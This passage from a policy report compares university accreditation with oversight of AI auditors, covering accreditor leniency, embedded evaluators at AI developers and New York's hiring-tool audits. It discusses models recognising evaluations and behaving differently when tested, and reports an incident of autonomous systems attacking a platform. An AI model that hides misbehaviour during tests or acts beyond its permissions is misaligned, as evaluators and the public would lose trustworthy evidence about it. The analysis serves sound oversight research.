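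Student ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. Students choose whether to post them, and the ratings may reflect things other than the quality of the degree. One review reproduced in QAA's *The wisdom of students* complains about timetabling and a shortage of rooms and lecturers, and praises the work placement. These matter to students but don't show whether a chemistry degree covers enough chemistry. A reviewer could therefore be right to approve a university whose students are unhappy, if its degrees are sound.

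The QAA itself thought such comments were worth using. Its *Tapping into the wisdom of students* describes a 2018 pilot in which ten institutions used online student reviews to monitor quality. Rybinski's results are therefore a fair criticism of the English reports as guides to student experience, but much weaker evidence that the QAA misjudged academic standards.

### Action behind the scenes

Counting sanctions misses the other steps accreditors take with weak schools. An official from an accreditors' association told GAO that some accreditors would rather work with a weak school than penalise it. WSCUC's letters support this. In 104 of the 359 positive letters, WSCUC ordered a special visit to check on progress.

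But WSCUC did not particularly target these visits at universities with weak student outcomes. It cited staffing or finances in 71% of positive letters that ordered a visit and about 58% of those that didn't, and it cited student outcomes about equally often in both groups. Private pressure may still improve a university, but it does little to help an applicant, who sees the same accredited status either way, or a customer choosing between two certified AI developers.

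Patience with a weak institution also has drawbacks. The Center for American Progress concluded that the accreditor of CEHE, a troubled chain of colleges, could have followed all the rules and still not stopped the company's "waste and abuse until far too late". The rules set deadlines for improvement but contained loopholes.

### Telling deterrence from leniency

Sanctions might be rare because the threat of them works. Some weak institutions never reach a verdict. When the QAA began reviewing "alternative providers", mostly private colleges, 459 applied. By the time the QAA reported on 2013–15, 238 had withdrawn before review, stopped offering higher education, merged, closed or received a negative result. Only seven had left after failing a review in those two years, so a count of failures would miss most of the departures. Some colleges closed for commercial reasons, so it is impossible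 to tell how many left because they faced a review. American accreditors also told GAO that they turn away applicants that fall short.

Deterrence and leniency both produce few sanctions, but they should leave different evidence elsewhere.

| Evidence | If the threat works | If accreditors are lenient | American record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak colleges among those approved | Few | Many | Many, though intake explains part of this |
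| Treatment of the weak colleges that remain | Most receive a sanction | Most escape | Most escape |
| Timing of improvement | Before reviews, and more when sanctions become likelier | Unrelated to reviews or sanctions | Engineering programmes may have improved before their reviews |
| Second review of approved colleges by an independent team | Few serious faults | Many serious faults | Not tested in these studies |

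According to Third Way, 37% of accredited colleges that mainly award bachelor's degrees graduated fewer than half their students in a recent year. Ithaka S+R found that students at four-year institutions with graduation rates below 33% received $16 billion in government aid in 2014. The students these colleges admit could account for many of the low rates, but even after Klasik and Hutt adjusted for differences in intake, many colleges in good standing did worse than those that had lost accreditation.

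The low risk of a sanction makes it harder to argue that accreditors deter poor performance. Institutions with some of the lowest graduation rates faced a 9% chance of action by a regional accreditor. That is a weak threat, although even a small chance may frighten some colleges, because losing federal aid would close many of them. The threat from national accreditors gives schools little reason to improve student outcomes, because schools with good outcomes faced nearly the same risk.

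The record looks more like leniency than deterrence, at least on student outcomes. A second review would test this better than counting more sanctions. An accreditor could pick approved universities at random and send a new team that did not know the first team's findings. If the new team found few serious faults, that would suggest sanctions are rare because serious faults are rare.

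## Whether it helps to supervise the accreditors

An accreditor that tolerates weak universities might become stricter if it could lose its own approval. The US Department of Education can withdraw that approval, and whoever accredits AI auditors will need a similar supervisor. In both cases, the supervisor sees most of the accreditor's work second-hand.

Ithaka S+R tried to measure the effect of this supervision in *Overseeing the Overseers* (2022) by examining a change in federal law and a federal decision to publish figures on each accreditor.

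### A new law and one large accreditor

Congress last renewed the Higher Education Act in 2008, and the new version required accreditors to cover several more subjects, such as how universities treat credits earned elsewhere. SACSCOC, which accredits universities in the American South, took until 2012 to put its revised rules into force. The rules required universities to publish their criteria for accepting credits, define a credit hour, evaluate student outcomes in light of their own mission, and guard against fraud in distance learning. Ithaka S+R chose to study SACSCOC because it had the best historical records online, while most other regional accreditors had none.

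SACSCOC renews a university's accreditation through a periodic review called reaffirmation, so some universities came under the new rules years before others. Ithaka S+R compared universities that began a review in 2009 or 2010, under the old rules, with those that began one between 2012 and 2014. It left out 2011 because the records don't show which rules applied.

At the universities that faced the new rules, the number of bachelor's degrees per 100 full-time-equivalent students rose by 0.87, from 18.9 to 19.8. At the others it fell by 0.46, from 20.4 to 20.0. The difference between these changes, called the difference-in-differences, is 1.33. Adjusting for the universities' students, state funding and local unemployment reduces the estimate to 1.03.

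The standard errors in the table measure how much each estimate might vary by chance. The last column gives the range within about two standard errors of each estimate.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degrees per 100 students, four-year institutions | +1.03 | 1.05 | −1.0 to +3.1 |
| Associate's degrees per 100 students, two-year colleges | +0.19 | 0.88 | −1.5 to +1.9 |
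| Median student debt | −$47 | $232 | −$501 to +$407 |
| One-year loan repayment rate, percentage points | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Denial of reaffirmation, percentage points | +3.1 | 1.0 | +1.2 to +5.1 |

None of the four student outcomes changed by more than chance could explain. For debt and repayment, the ranges are narrow enough to make a large benefit unlikely. The range for bachelor's degrees is much wider. It includes three extra degrees per 100 students, which would be a big improvement on the starting rate of 19.

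The study's outcome data also end too early to show slow improvements. They stop in 2014, but the universities under the new rules received their decisions between 2015 and 2017. Most of the students who earned bachelor's degrees by 2014 had enrolled before the rules took effect.

The law was a poor test of strict supervision. It gave universities more freedom to define their own success, so SACSCOC let them cite graduation rates, student portfolios or "other means of demonstrating achievement goals". The requirement to publish the rules on transferring credits may be useful, but it probably wouldn't improve teaching much.

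The rise in denials may not show that supervision made SACSCOC stricter. Each university in the sample came up for reaffirmation only once, so the study couldn't compare that decision with an earlier one on the same university. SACSCOC's sanctions and other negative actions also didn't rise overall. They varied from 41 in 2011 to 26 in 2014, and a university's chance of receiving one fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points when the new rules came in (standard error 1.4). SACSCOC may have become tougher at scheduled reviews and more lenient between them.

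### Publishing figures on each accreditor

Supervision looked more effective in the second test. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI) advises the department on which accreditors to recognise. The education secretary, the leaders of the House and the leaders of the Senate each choose six of its 18 members. In 2016, after two large for-profit college chains collapsed, NACIQI began a pilot that used public dashboards to compare accreditors by the debt, loan defaults and graduation rates of students at the colleges they accredited. Members then asked accreditors about the figures at public meetings.

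Ithaka S+R followed 3,783 institutions from 2012 to 2019 and checked whether their results departed from the earlier trend. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Immediate change in 2016 | Change in the yearly trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default rate | −0.48 (0.11) | +0.08 (0.05) |
| Graduation rate, four-year institutions | −0.26 (0.24) | +0.71 (0.12) |
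| Graduation rate, shorter programmes | +1.26 (0.32) | +0.90 (0.15) |

These gains are larger than those the law produced, and most are unlikely to be due to chance. But every accreditor got a dashboard, so there was no comparison group. Anything else that improved graduation rates in those years would look like an effect of the dashboards.

The government had also launched the College Scorecard, a public website with figures on individual colleges, in 2015. When Ithaka S+R moved the starting date to 2015, graduation rates again rose faster afterwards, and the immediate fall in defaults was 1.8 points, almost four times as large as with the original date. The data can't separate the effects of the two policies. Timing is also a problem, because the graduation rate allows six years for a four-year degree. The 2017 figure therefore describes students who enrolled in 2011, and the dashboards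 could have affected only the end of their studies.

Ithaka S+R warns against reading these results as cause and effect, but still suggests that publicity about accreditors that approve poorly performing colleges "may do more to immediately improve student outcomes than anything else". That claim is too strong for a study without a comparison group, especially since accreditors' own dashboards later produced only small gains that faded.

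In interviews for Ithaka S+R's *Beyond Standards* (2024), the heads of accreditors also said that the federal dashboards had little effect on their work. They already had much of the data, and they wanted to know which students a college served before judging its graduation rate. If publicity did help, it may have worked by embarrassing colleges directly. Accreditors may also have responded, since in 2016 the seven regional accreditors announced that they would look more closely at colleges with low graduation rates.

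### What the department may not ask

Federal law requires accreditors to have standards on student achievement but forbids the education secretary to specify them. Suppose an accreditor keeps approving a college where one student in ten graduates. The department can check whether the accreditor has a standard and followed its own procedures, but it cannot say that 10% is too low. As Ithaka S+R explains in its 2026 policy brief, the department also cannot assess how much weight the accreditor gave to the graduation rate.

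The gap matters because some accredited colleges do very badly. Third Way's *So You Want to Be an Accreditor* counts 116 that mainly award bachelor's degrees and graduated less than a quarter of their students in 2022–23. They took in more than $4 billion in financial aid that year. The department had tried to put minimum performance levels in the 2008 law, but opposition from accreditors blocked them.

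An agency that approves AI auditors would be in the same position if the law let it require a policy on missed faults, which every applicant could write, but not cap the number of faults an auditor may miss.

Europe's register of quality agencies has a similar limit. To join, an agency must follow a set of guidelines, but their drafters state that these "are not standards for quality". They cover matters such as how an agency conducts reviews, publishes reports and handles complaints. Two agencies can therefore accept very different levels of teaching quality and both stay on the register.

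### Files that are old when anyone reads them

American accreditors submit their applications two years before NACIQI discusses them. A department analyst reads the file, visits the accreditor and writes a draft report. The accreditor then has at least 180 days to respond, and the committee receives the final report at least 30 days before its meeting. A March notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, listed the accreditors due before the committee in 2027.

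For *Beyond Standards*, Ithaka S+R interviewed seven current or former heads of accreditors, two former NACIQI members and two department officials. One accreditor's head described the application as a "multi-thousand-page document that takes us a year to produce". Another called the materials "immediately outdated". Sometimes a new administration changed the regulations after an accreditor had applied, leaving it unsure what evidence it needed. None of the heads thought preparing the application improved their work.

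The committee's members can't question an accreditor before the meeting, and accreditors can't bring new documents to answer the questions they hear there. Outsiders have little chance to supply the missing information. The Century Foundation, a think tank, pointed out in 2022 that the public had to comment a year before a meeting. At the February 2022 meeting, five accreditors of individual programmes were seeking renewal, and nobody had sent a comment on any of them.

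A two-year delay would do more damage in AI. An auditor that applied in December 2024 would have described how it tested that year's models, and the approving body would only now be reading about those tests.

In 2013 the department had a lighter process, which let most accreditors submit evidence on only the criteria that mattered most for quality. It later revised its regulations, so the guidance for this process needed an update to stay in force, and by 2024 the department still hadn't made one. The analyst can still spend up to two weeks with the accreditor's staff, which resembles a watched audit. One accreditor's head called the analyst a "critically important partner", which suggests a useful exchange but also a risk that the analyst becomes too friendly to criticise the accreditor.

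### How accreditors prepare for their own review

Accreditors study their reviewers much as universities do. The head of one accreditor told Ithaka S+R that "we do very extensive homework" to learn what committee members might care about. Accreditors watch the members question other applicants, then prepare answers to the same questions.

Supervision has changed some of what accreditors do. When NACIQI members kept asking how students could complain about a college, and whether they could do so anonymously, several accreditors clarified or rewrote their complaint procedures. Students may well have benefited. But the heads of the accreditors said the committee had little influence on their standards for universities, and complaint procedures were the only example of its influence that came up.

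People who run accreditors have reason to play down outside influence, and no serving committee member agreed to an interview. However, a former member gave a similar account, saying that new members arrived hoping to improve quality across the country and found they couldn't. The 2026 brief relies on the same interviews, so it adds no independent support.

The history of SACSCOC suggests that federal review has a little more influence than the heads described. SACSCOC finished revising its main standards shortly before its own federal review in June 2012. An upcoming review can evidently hurry an accreditor into doing what the law requires, though in this case the law required little about results.

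### ACICS loses recognition twice

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) approved mostly for-profit colleges, including campuses of Corinthian Colleges and ITT Tech, the two chains whose collapse led to the dashboards. *Overseeing the Overseers* reports that ACICS named institutions under investigation to its honour roll 90 times between 2010 and 2015. In three of those years, it approved 17 institutions, campuses or companies under investigation to receive more than $5.7 billion in federal funds.

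| Date | What happened to ACICS |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | NACIQI recommends withdrawing recognition |
| December 2016 | The education secretary withdraws it |
| March 2018 | A federal judge sends the case back because the department had ignored relevant evidence |
| April 2018 | A new secretary restores recognition while the department reconsiders |
| November 2018 | The secretary restores it fully |
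| June 2021 | The department, under another administration, withdraws it again |
| August 2022 | ACICS loses its final appeal within the department |

The department did eventually stop recognising ACICS, so recognition is more than a formality. But it acted after Corinthian had collapsed, when the problems had already been widely reported. Someone checking in 2012 whether an ACICS-approved college was sound would have learned very little from the government's recognition of ACICS.

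The reversals also weaken the threat of removal. In the earlier example, an AI auditor saved $350,000 on each lenient audit and stood to lose $7 million in future profits if it lost accreditation. If appeals and changes of government kept it in business for five more years, with ten lenient audits a year, it would save $17.5 million, two and a half times what it stood to lose. The judge still had a point, because an honest auditor also needs protection from a department that doesn't read its evidence.

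### When universities can choose their accreditor

Until 2020, a university that wanted a regional accreditor generally had to use the one for its part of the country. The US Department of Education then ended the regional boundaries. Universities also no longer need the education secretary's approval to change accreditors, according to ACTA, an advocacy group for trustees and alumni that supports the change. The secretary can still stop a university from switching if it is trying to escape discipline.

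Letting universities choose their accreditor could reward accreditors that offer better or cheaper reviews, but it could also reward lenient ones. Suppose 100 weak universities are split evenly between an accreditor that would sanction 10% of them and one that would sanction 2%. Together, the accreditors impose six sanctions. If all the weak universities move to the lenient accreditor, the total falls to two, although neither accreditor has changed its standards. The strict accreditor also loses 50 fee-paying members, which gives it a reason to relax its standards.

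When the U.S. Department of Education wrote the new rules in 2019, it expected that institutions with poor results "could find more lenient accrediting agencies". It thought growth at strong institutions might offset the effect on loan repayment. In its August 2026 draft, the department noted that few institutions had changed accreditors.

That is only mildly reassuring, because changing accreditor takes a lot of work and the established regional accreditors have similar standards, so weak universities had little to gain by moving. Changing accreditor may soon become easier, and the accreditors' standards may soon differ more.

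### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The American Council on Education (2026), an association of universities, traces the new regulations to an executive order on accreditation that President Trump signed in April 2025. A committee of negotiators approved a draft in May 2026. The council's *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation* reports that the representatives of students and of veterans abstained. The department issued the final rule in October, and it takes effect in July 2027.

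One part of the rule addresses the complaint that accreditors ignore results. Under the draft, accreditors would have to pay more attention to completion, pass rates in licensing exams and graduates' economic gains. This could help, but the department still can't set a minimum level for student achievement, because only Congress can lift the ban on doing so.

Other parts of the overhaul make it easier to start an accreditor and easier for colleges to switch to a new one. Nicholas Kent, the department's chief higher-education official, accuses existing accreditors of acting as "a cartel to protect their interests" (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*). He expects competition to make them focus on students. GAO's finding that accreditors seldom penalise weak colleges gives him some support, but it doesn't show that new accreditors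 would be stricter, since they also have to attract colleges that can go elsewhere.

The rule also gives the government more say over matters unrelated to whether students learn. Spitalniak reports that accreditors must consider a college's policies on intellectual diversity and may not enforce diversity requirements that the administration considers illegal. Critics told Blake that recognition would become a political tool. Supporters reply that accreditors had been pushing an ideology of their own. Ithaka S+R's *Accreditation, Outcomes, and Accountability* reports that NACIQI's 2025 summer meeting was postponed and that new appointments altered its political balance.

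AI auditors could face similar pressure. An auditor that needs a government's approval may hesitate to criticise a developer the government favours, or may look hardest for the faults the current administration cares about. Fixed approval terms and published reasons for every refusal would make such pressure easier to see but would not rule it out.

### An accreditor founded by the universities it will judge

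The public university systems of six southern states, including Florida, Texas and North Carolina, are setting up the Commission for Public Higher Education. Florida and the Trump administration provide money, and appointees of the university systems largely oversee it, according to *State lawmakers eye accreditation policy changes as new agency forms* (McLean, 2026). Several states have passed or proposed measures that would make it easier for their universities to join.

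The arrangement resembles a group of AI developers founding the firm that audits them. A state may well want to know which of its universities are weak, since it pays for them, but it also loses money and prestige if one fails a review. In addition, the university systems under review appoint the people who oversee the commission.

The commission presents itself as more concerned with results than existing accreditors. Appalachian State University's *Commission for Public Higher Education Accreditation Information* gives similar reasons for applying and says the university hopes for a more efficient process designed for public universities. These hopes are reasonable, but there is no record of decisions yet to compare them with. The commission will start with ten universities and plans to seek federal recognition in 2027, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet.

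Appalachian State is keeping its SACSCOC accreditation while it considers the new commission. Two accreditors will therefore have examined the same university, and the department could compare their findings before deciding whether to recognise the new commission.

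## Whether AI audits differ from university reviews

American accreditors rarely penalise colleges whose students do badly, and supervising the accreditors more closely has had little measurable effect. AI auditors might do better, because they can test a system directly and as often as they like. But the best-known developers decide what an auditor sees, and they release new models far more often than any accreditor reviews a university.

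| Feature | University reviews | AI audits | Compared with universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tests | Hard to separate good teaching from good students | Auditors can test many claims on the system itself | Easier |
| Wait for results | Years | Hours to months for many faults | Easier |
| Repeating a review | A second team sees different students and staff | A second auditor can test an identical copy | Easier |
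| Behaviour under review | Staff rehearse for the visit | Some models recognise some tests | Harder to judge |
| Pace of change | Slow, with reviews every five to ten years | Leading developers release a model about every two months | Harder |
| Clients | Hundreds for a large accreditor | A handful at the frontier, many elsewhere | Harder at the frontier |
| Access | Universities risk losing student aid if they refuse | Developers usually decide | Harder |
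| Standards | Settled, but vague about results | Unsettled | Harder for now |
| Cost of a good file | Falling | Falling | Similar |

### Faults an auditor can find in an afternoon

An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool treats women worse than men can submit 10,000 applications twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the selection rates. If the tool selects about 30% of applications, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.3 percentage points between the two rates. A second auditor can repeat the test on a copy of the same tool the next day.

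Suppose a reviewer wants to compare graduation rates at two universities that each admit 1,000 students a year. The official figures take six years to arrive. Even then, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points, and the universities may have admitted different kinds of students.

This is the strongest reason to expect more from AI auditors than from university accreditors, but it applies only to testable claims, and only if the auditor can get the necessary data. Much of the evidence about harm appears after a customer starts using an AI system. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the customer holds this evidence, if anyone collects it, while the developer holds the information about how the system works. They describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data about its own algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency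 could not supply it reliably or on time, which delayed later audits.

Outside evaluators can also be quick and frank. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company gave the evaluator METR non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

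METR (2026) released two versions of the review in May. One covers the report as METR first received it and the other covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see how far Anthropic's revisions answered the criticism. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its next review, so this is decent evidence that dependence doesn't always stop an evaluator from publishing criticism. But it is a single case, and METR has a reputation for independence to protect.

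### When a model recognises the test

University reviewers know that universities prepare for their visits, but an AI auditor may not know whether a model behaves the same way in a test as it will with users. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models speculated during evaluations that they might be in a test. Auditors can notice this mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at concealing such suspicions.

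An audit could miss misbehaviour if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of an auditor's 100 tests, the auditor is almost certain to see it misbehave at least once. If it recognises 90% of tests, the auditor has about a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Running 1,000 tests at that recognition rate would almost certainly reveal the misbehaviour, but no number of tests would reveal it if the model recognised them all.

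The natural remedy is to look at what the model does in everyday use. In principle this is easier than for a university, where nobody records every lecture. Computers can record everything a model does, but those records belong to the developer.

### Who decides what the auditor sees

According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers largely control what an evaluation covers, who carries it out, who pays and what becomes public. Some have given evaluators very little time. A university would find it much harder to treat its accreditor this way, because its students' access to federal aid depends on accreditation. A large accreditor can also withstand losing a member, while an evaluator of the most advanced models may have only a few possible clients. Auditors of hiring tools are in a better position because many companies make such tools.

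Access had begun to improve by early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had allowed. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give evaluators embedded in the companies employee-like access, which would go further.

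In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others in the field ask developers to choose evaluators that keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask developers to embed several organisations and let them disclose where they disagree.

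Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and the evaluator SecureBio. Anthropic's promise of enough access to "meaningfully evaluate risks" is vague, as Kalkar and colleagues object, and does not specify who decides how much is enough.

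OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
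| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Six people working for four months can learn far more than a university review team that visits for a few days, but they will work under restrictions that would hamper such a team. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations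 seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The limits on publication may matter even more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public report could be accurate and favourable even if the worst problem was in a model it had to leave out.

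Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI provides a formal statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions or refused statements limit its conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and didn't get. These disclosures are valuable because readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see are less likely to mistake a lack of reported problems for a clean result.

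A dispute began within weeks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such arrangements "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the access OpenAI had initially intended to give. Chen also complained that Meinke had spoken out while discussions were continuing.

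Those discussions may still lead to wider access. But accrediting Apollo Research wouldn't have prevented the dispute, because the two sides disagree about access, not Apollo Research's competence. Even an excellent auditor who sees only one part of one model's training can't say much about the rest.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found a similar limit when they examined 12 African evaluation projects and the joint exercises of a network of government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, data, funding or access to models were never more than partly independent. In a 2025 exercise, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and translated test data, but there is no record that they ran any of the models.

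### Models that change before the audit comes out

A good audit of an AI model can be out of date almost as soon as it is published, whereas a good review of a chemistry department probably stays useful for years. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's February report, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, came out on 8 May, and by 20 May Anthropic had already published its safety documentation for Opus 4.7.

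A developer that releases a model every two months would release about six during one year of an auditor's accreditation in Singapore, and at least 30 between two full reviews of a university. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to reassess each new version. They add that even an unchanged system may need a new audit, because researchers sometimes find that the old method missed something.

Faults can also appear before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version shortly before release couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking work as an embedded evaluator, but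 the point about timing still holds.

Because AI models change quickly, an auditor could review the company's procedures, which change more slowly. But this approach shares a weakness with university reviews, since sound procedures may coexist with poor results. It may be better to take advantage of how quickly models change. An auditor who judges six models a year soon has a record that an accreditor can compare with what later went wrong, whereas a university accreditor that reviews a college every ten years learns about its own mistakes very slowly.

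### Files that cost almost nothing

An accreditor learns something from a good application file only if a careless firm would have struggled to produce it. Suppose accreditation is worth $50,000 to an audit firm. A careful firm can write its manual for $20,000 because it only has to describe what it already does. A careless firm would have to spend $80,000 inventing procedures, training records and sample reports that agree with one another. Only the careful firm applies, so a good file is strong evidence of good work.

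Language models now write plausible policies and reports at almost no cost. If they reduce the two firms' costs to $1,000 and $4,000, both firms apply, and the accreditor can't use the files to tell them apart. The same problem affects universities. Most of the evidence on accreditation comes from years when people had to write self-studies themselves, so it may overstate how much an accreditor can learn from a self-study today.

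If software writes the manual, an audit firm needn't move 40 hours from testing to paperwork, which also weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Paperwork may therefore harm audits less than it used to, but accreditors may also learn less about the audits from it. The time saved would be lost if accreditors responded by asking for more documents that staff have to check.

Audit reports, like the policies they assess, can come from a template. A software company might draft its customers' security policies, collect their evidence and send everything to an audit firm, which copies most of the wording into its own report. Each report might look thorough, but anyone who compared 50 of them would find the same sentences about 50 different companies, perhaps with the same mistakes. A customer sees only one report, but an accreditor can ask for all of them. Similar wording wouldn't prove that the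 firm had skipped the work, since standards often require fixed phrases, but identical test results would be much harder to explain.

Records of what a system did are better evidence than policies, if nobody has altered them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading evidence about AI agents by who could have tampered with it. An agent's own account of its actions gets the lowest grade. Logs that the developer controls come next, followed by logs that nobody can change later without detection. The highest grade goes to records made in a protected environment that prevents anyone from fabricating them. By this measure, an auditor with complete access to a developer's ordinary logs still has fairly weak evidence.

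Even a genuine record may cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. Nobody had tampered with those records, but an auditor who assumed they covered the whole page could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Auditors may use AI to read all these files and to run tests. That saves time but creates a risk with no close parallel in university reviews, because the auditor's AI may share a model with the system under audit and miss the same faults. If each misses a fault with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula becomes:

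P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two auditors each miss a quarter of faults, like the three in the earlier example. Both will miss about 6% of faults if their misses are unrelated, and about 16% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, any number of AI auditors is worth at most two independent ones. Buying them from different companies may not solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

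### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, an independent auditor has had to check each hiring tool every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Null Compliance*. Their 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The 373 employers without a published audit had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and employers have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover the ones they use. Outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law, which is the situation the title describes. Hilke Schellmann,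 a journalism professor and author of a book on hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in comments to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals.

That discretion also limits what anyone can learn from the published audits. An employer with a bad result has more reason than others to decide that its tool falls outside the law. If many do so, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are, even if every auditor's calculations are correct.

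For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the system. Auditors found it hard to get data from employers and the companies that sell the tools, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find, and by early November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They note that even some auditors who produced such reports say the audits don't fully evaluate a hiring tool.

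In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance. Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144* adds that the department relied on complaints. This was a poor way to find violations, because applicants who never receive a notice may not know they have anything to complain about.

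*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible problems at the same companies. The comptroller's review comes close to the independent second review that the studies of university accreditors lacked, and it suggests that the department found few problems because it missed them. However, the 17 are only potential violations, and the comptroller was checking compliance with the law, not whether the hiring tools were biased.

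Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Lawyers and consultants have told employers to expect stricter checks, but the department's promise to enforce the law is not yet evidence of better audits.

| Problem in New York | What failed | Would accrediting auditors help? |
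|---|---|---|
| Employers can decide that the law doesn't cover their tools | The law's scope | No |
| The city's checks missed possible violations | Enforcement | No |
| Auditors struggled to get data | Access | Only if accreditation came with a right to the data |
| People disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor | Auditors' qualifications | Yes |
| The required ratio can look good for a tool that picks people at random | The method in the law | No, accredited auditors would calculate the same ratio |

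Most of these problems would remain even if every auditor in New York were excellent, so the case is weak evidence that AI auditors do poor work. It is good evidence that a legal duty to hire an auditor may produce few audits. Unlike an American university without accreditation, an employer in New York that published no audit had little to lose unless somebody complained.

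## Testing auditors on their work instead of their files

New York's comptroller rechecked 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and found possible violations the city had missed. An accreditor could similarly test AI auditors by re-examining companies they have audited. It could also watch them work, visit without warning, or give them a case whose faults it already knows.

| Method | What the accreditor does | What it can catch | How an auditor could game it |
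|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed audit | Follows an audit from start to finish | Missing expertise, skipped steps, giving in to the client | Send the best team and take extra care |
| Unannounced visit | Asks without warning to see audits in progress | Records written after the event, unqualified staff doing the work | Stall the visitors, or keep one tidy audit ready to show |
| Repeated audit | Has another team redo a sample of finished audits | Missed faults, invented results | Guess which audits the accreditor will pick and work harder on those |
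| Blind proficiency test | Hides known faults in ordinary work | How many faults the auditor misses | Recognise the test, or get the answers from someone who has taken it |

### Watching changes the work

ANAB and UKAS already watch certifiers at work, but the certifier's staff know they are being watched. Research on American hospitals gives some idea of how much that matters. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. All were covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people.

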